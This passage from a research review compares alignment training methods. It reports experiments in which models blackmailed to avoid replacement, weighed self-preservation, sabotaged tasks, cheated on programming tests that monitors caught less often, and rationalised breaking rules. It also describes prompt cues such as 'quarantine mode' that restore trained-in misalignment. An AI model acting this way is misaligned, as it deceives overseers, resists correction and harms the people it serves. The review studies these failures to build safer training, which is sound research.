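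Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their strongest evidence is that the rate rose to 19 percent when they skipped the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution (a long statement of how Claude should think and behave). But rewriting can change the advice as well as the reasons for it. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers could keep each recommendation and replace its explanation with unrelated text of the same length.

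The transfer from advice to action is still good evidence of a broad disposition. The model had learned to discuss other people's dilemmas in chat, and it then behaved better when it had tools and faced a dilemma of its own. In one transcript after the training, it considered blackmail, spreading gossip about an affair, raising concerns with management and preserving itself by technical means, then decided to accept its replacement. That looks like more than a learned aversion to blackmail. However, the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, and the scenarios don't test how much a model would give up to behave well.

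### Documents and stories about a good assistant

The researchers also trained pretrained models on articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, followed by a small set of ordinary chats. They added stories in which AI characters behave well and the narrator describes their thinking. Some of the characters set boundaries or cope with self-criticism in difficult conversations. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but training on a large collection of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind AI systems would work.

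Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. The correlation is weak evidence, because training on more documents would probably improve both measures. The models also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, so a model can learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

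Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to further train four versions of a smaller model, three of which had already been trained on the documents. All four improved, and those three kept their advantage. OpenAI's documents, by contrast, had no consistent effect on most tests after reinforcement learning. The amount of text can't explain the difference, since both companies used roughly 300 million tokens. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which its documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

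*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and co-authors, also starts with documents about how a model should behave. When Baines and colleagues reproduced the method, opposing examples offset much of its benefit. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), Li and co-authors compared a specification of bare rules with one that also explained the values behind them. With the explanations, models less often reinterpreted their rules to justify breaking them. The explanations changed how models applied the rules, not only whether they could recite them, but this doesn't show that the models pursue the underlying values.

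### Whether internet text caused the blackmail

Anthropic's explanation for the original blackmail bears directly on whether harmful text changes a model's conduct. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training for helpfulness and harmlessness, or other training such as that for capabilities, could have accidentally encouraged blackmail. They favour a third explanation, that safety training left a gap and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They suggest that it continued the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story, portraying the AI in a way it had most likely learned from science fiction.

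They offer several pieces of evidence:

- In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a random name instead of Claude.
- Training on 14 million tokens of stories about good AI systems reduced misconduct, with no change to the later training.
- Misconduct fell during reinforcement learning for harmlessness, even in the model that had read no documents.
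- Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. Adding descriptions of tools to such training made misconduct fall faster, although the model never needed the tools.

The evidence for a gap in safety training is fairly good. The effect of the name suggests that training tied good conduct to the Claude character and that less of it carried over to other characters. The effect is also evidence against a fixed objective of self-preservation or sabotage, because such an objective should not depend so much on a name.

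The evidence that the behaviour came from stories about evil AI systems is much weaker. Good stories could counteract the tendency even if it came from thrillers about human blackmailers or from the prompt's emphasis on the model's goal. The reinforcement learning result is also weak evidence about training for capabilities, because the researchers used only environments that targeted harmlessness.

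A direct test of Anthropic's claim about science fiction would remove stories about treacherous AI systems from pretraining, repeat the later training and run the blackmail scenario again. In the closest existing experiment, Geodesic filtered out most text about AI, including favourable text, and this only slightly reduced small models' bad choices after post-training. The claim is therefore plausible, but Anthropic's experiments do not establish it.

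### How inoculation prompting works

In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the bad behaviour in the training prompts but not afterwards. This helps when they can't remove that behaviour from the data without losing something useful. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and co-authors fine-tuned a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After training, the model rarely gave misaligned answers when that instruction was absent.

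Besides giving the model an innocent explanation for the bad reply, as in the earlier persona calculation, the instruction reduces how much the model has to change. The training loss on a reply is

loss = −log P(reply | prompt)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model would write a certain piece of insecure code with probability 0.02 after an ordinary request and 0.6 after the malicious instruction. The loss is about 3.9 after the ordinary request and 0.5 after the malicious instruction, so there is much less for training to correct when the instruction is present.

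Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, suggest that training can reduce the remaining loss in two ways, by shifting the model's general tendencies or by tying the behaviour to features of the training context. A simple way to write this is

logit P(misaligned reply) = a + b · c

where c is 1 if the prompt contains a cue from training and 0 if it doesn't. The general tendency is a, and b is the extra effect of the cue. Inoculation should keep a low. A test without the cue measures only a, so it can't show whether b has grown.

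*Inoculation Prompting* shows that b does grow. The inoculated models became misaligned again when told that they were evil. Telling them that they wrote insecure code, or that they wrote secure code, also brought back some of the behaviour. The models had learned the behaviour but did not show it by default.

Kutasov and colleagues reversed this arrangement by placing an instruction to stop at nothing before transcripts of good behaviour. Training on these reduced misconduct more than the same transcripts would have without the instruction. The model had to learn to behave well despite a prompt that encouraged the opposite.

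### Inoculation before post-training

An ordinary inoculation prompt uses words that may also appear in a user's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid this in their quarantine experiment by inventing a token for the mode that allowed unsafe behaviour. The token got its meaning only from the midtraining documents, and developers could prevent the model from writing it.

The documents reduced misalignment after fine-tuning on risky advice. But the boundary did not fully hold when the researchers told the finished model, in ordinary words and without the special token, that it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode.

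| Model and test prompt | Risky advice (%) | Misalignment on broader tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No documents, no cue | 49 | 41 |
| Documents, no cue | 21 | 17 |
| Documents, "quarantine mode" | 51 | 37 |
| Documents, "simulation mode" | 43 | 33 |
| Documents, "sandbox mode" | 38 | 27 |

The word "quarantine" removed nearly all of the benefit. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the same prompts had produced almost no misalignment, so the cues brought back something the model had learned from that advice.

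The content of the documents explains only part of their effect. In the control documents, the AI in quarantine mode either related every question to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaved normally. These controls reduced misalignment on the broader tests by about 13 points on average, compared with about 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. Simply learning that a special mode exists may help a model confine what it learns there. However, the controls failed when O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward harmful advice.

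Most of the documents showed the AI's replies word for word, with comments from a researcher. These worked better than purely descriptive documents, but the descriptive set was also smaller. More text did not always reduce misalignment, which was lowest with 300 million tokens and higher with 1.8 billion. The researchers suggest that a model trained on too many of these documents may learn the examples of misconduct better than the condition attached to them.

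The method preserved useful lessons. When the risky advice was in German or Shakespearean English, the model kept the style outside quarantine mode while giving less risky advice. But ordinary inoculation prompting is still the stronger method overall, because it reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests. The documents were more consistent in the simplest reinforcement learning task, where prompting failed in at least one run. Prompting did better when the task also rewarded following formatting instructions.

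### Misalignment tied to a context

Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same problem after several other remedies. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. When fish recipes made up 20 percent of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time.

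They also diluted the insecure code with good chats, trained on good chats afterwards, and revisited the educational version of the insecure code. The cues were prompts that asked for answers as Python code or mentioned preparing materials for a class.

| Training | Standard questions (%) | With a cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats (GPT-4o) | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats (GPT-4.1) | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
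| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats (GPT-4o) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Insecure code requested for a class (GPT-4.1) | near 0 | 7.1 |

These results show that dilution can hide misalignment from the usual tests. The case against later training on good chats is much weaker, because in this experiment the good chats left a rate of only 0.4 percent, removing nearly all of the misalignment that the researchers could detect.

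The last row partly addresses the referee's doubt about the educational control. GPT-4.1 still learned to misbehave in class-like contexts when the code had a harmless purpose, although GPT-4o showed the effect in only 0.3 percent of answers. The code's purpose still mattered, but part of its effect was on where the misalignment appeared.

Some of the cues were hard to predict. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. They inoculated it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When given that instruction after training, the models almost always gave their name as Hitler, and some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A model hiding an objective would be more likely to respond to whether it would be caught than to a few shared words. The pattern looks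 more like a persona or habit attached to a context, though the misbehaviour can spread to many subjects once a cue is present.

Two features of training made the inoculation prompt less likely to trigger misalignment later. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, the prompt triggered misalignment in 11.6 percent of answers, compared with 21.6 percent when it was trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. When the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the empty markers around it, the rate still fell to 6.3 percent, so the reasoning itself accounts for only a small part of the drop.

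Reinforcement learning has both features, which may help explain why inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in the reward-hacking experiments of MacDiarmid and colleagues. Anthropic has since started using inoculation prompting in training Claude. The same experiments produced a clear case of context-dependent misalignment, in which safety training on chats eliminated misconduct in chat tests but left up to 70 percent of it in some agentic tests.

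### Rewards that oppose a trained character

Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when later training rewards a model for breaking its rules. They first used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. After this training, the models nearly always chose American companies and the cheeses the constitution preferred, which the original model rarely did.

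The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The models with a trained character reached 60 percent by then and caught up by step 120. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on other prompts, the rate still reached 65 percent. A model trained without the rule against harm learned the harmful behaviour about as slowly, so the delay doesn't show that the rule itself slowed the learning.

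The trained models did not seem to have forgotten their rules. They preceded 92 percent of their harmful answers with reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so for 34 percent of its own. These excuses may not have caused the behaviour, since the original model gave harmful answers at a similar rate, often without an excuse. But the result shows that a model can know a rule, consider it in its reasoning and still break it.

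Another group of models learned to cheat on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one test rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the models with a trained character also learned to cheat. On single-turn writing tasks, however, these models still cheated about half as often as the original model, and their preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived both kinds of training. Character training therefore left lasting dispositions outside the behaviour the new rewards targeted. One drawback was that AI monitors caught fewer of these models' cheats on one set of programming tasks.

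Khursheed and colleagues compared three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from the good of America. The version made little difference. This seems to conflict with the results of Kutasov and colleagues and of Li and co-authors, but the reasons were unusual. The third version said to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on trust, which gives little guidance on what counts as harm. The advice to Claude's users, by contrast, worked through particular cases. The study also used only one character-training run for each constitution, on a fairly small model.

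The preference for America often faded even when the later training did not reward breaking any rules, while the preference for cheese mostly lasted. If the third model had treated the cheeses as a way to serve America, we might expect both preferences to fade together. The two preferences look more like separate dispositions than parts of one objective.

### Training a model never to refuse

Some developers train helpful-only models, which comply with requests that an ordinary assistant would refuse. Wang and colleagues found that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which in principle should differ only in its refusals, already had a misalignment score of 7 percent, concentrated in a few subjects. Fine-tuning it on some harmless human-written datasets raised the score by up to a factor of three. The researchers don't know whether this happens in other models.

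An earlier study by Khursheed and co-authors also found that simple training against refusals can cause emergent misalignment and an inconsistent character. Character training, which teaches the model what kind of assistant it should be, reduced both problems, so developers can use it to remove refusals with less damage. Neither result shows that the model has a harmful objective. A model that has learned never to refuse may instead have weaker safety dispositions in general or have adopted a less scrupulous persona.

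### Compassion for animals

Most of these methods concern values that developers already train into their models, which makes the effect of one intervention hard to isolate. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals because ordinary alignment training includes little about it. They wrote about 2,500 documents that linked concern for animals with good results and with helpful AI assistants, without telling the model to care about animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another on about as many questions with compassionate answers.

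The researchers tested both copies on 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and similar subjects. An AI judge scored each answer on whether it considered the animals' interests, offered less harmful alternatives and met other criteria. The researchers then trained the copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Score after documents (%) | Score after questions and answers (%) |
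|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the first copy trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second on only 0.19 million. The second copy's score also rose during the unrelated training, probably because the test partly rewards skill at answering questions.

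A model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for humans, whom the documents never mentioned, than a model trained on documents about urban density. A difference remained after further instruction training. This suggests a disposition broader than the training topics. But the test measures written answers with nothing at stake for the model, so it can't show that animal welfare is one of the model's objectives.

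Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that the effects of Geodesic's documents lasted longer than those of their own, and suggest that the order of training may explain why. Geodesic trained its models on documents before teaching them to be assistants, whereas in this comparison Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a finished assistant on their documents and used far less text.

### The methods compared

| Method | Effect on outputs | Evidence on objectives | Durability |
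|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fewer harmful replies, mainly through a change in the opening words | None, since the tests measure refusals | Weak against prewritten openings and fine-tuning, better with staged training |
| Test-like examples of good conduct | Small improvement, or a large one when the examples include reasons | Little, since broader misconduct did not improve | Less reliable far from the training examples |
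| Ethical advice to users | Misconduct in simulations fell from 22 to about 1 percent | Transfer from advice to action supports a broad disposition | Not tested separately under opposing rewards |
| Constitutional documents and stories | Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent | Some transfer, but models still distinguish Claude's beliefs from their own | Survived reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness |
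| Model Spec Midtraining | Fewer excuses for breaking rules, and less misconduct | Suggests a change in how models apply rules | Opposing examples offset much of the benefit |
| Inoculation prompting | Little misalignment on standard questions | Points to behaviour tied to a context | Related and sometimes opposite prompts can bring misalignment back |
| Inoculation Midtraining | Misalignment fell from 49 to 21 percent on trained topics and from 41 to 17 percent elsewhere | Documents can limit what a model generalises from bad examples | Words such as "quarantine" undo much of the benefit |
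| Diluting bad data with good chats | Near-zero misalignment on standard questions | Broad misbehaviour remains in some contexts | Cues from the bad data bring it back |
| Character training followed by opposing rewards | Models learn the rewarded misconduct, sometimes more slowly | Rules remain in the reasoning without controlling the conduct | Some preferences and honesty survive outside the rewarded behaviour |
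| Helpful-only training | Fewer refusals, with some wider misalignment | A changed disposition or persona, with no test of objectives | Harmless fine-tuning can increase the misalignment |
| Compassion midtraining | More concern for animals and people in written answers | Transfer to people suggests a disposition, but no choice had a cost | The advantage over question-and-answer training vanished after 5,000 unrelated examples |
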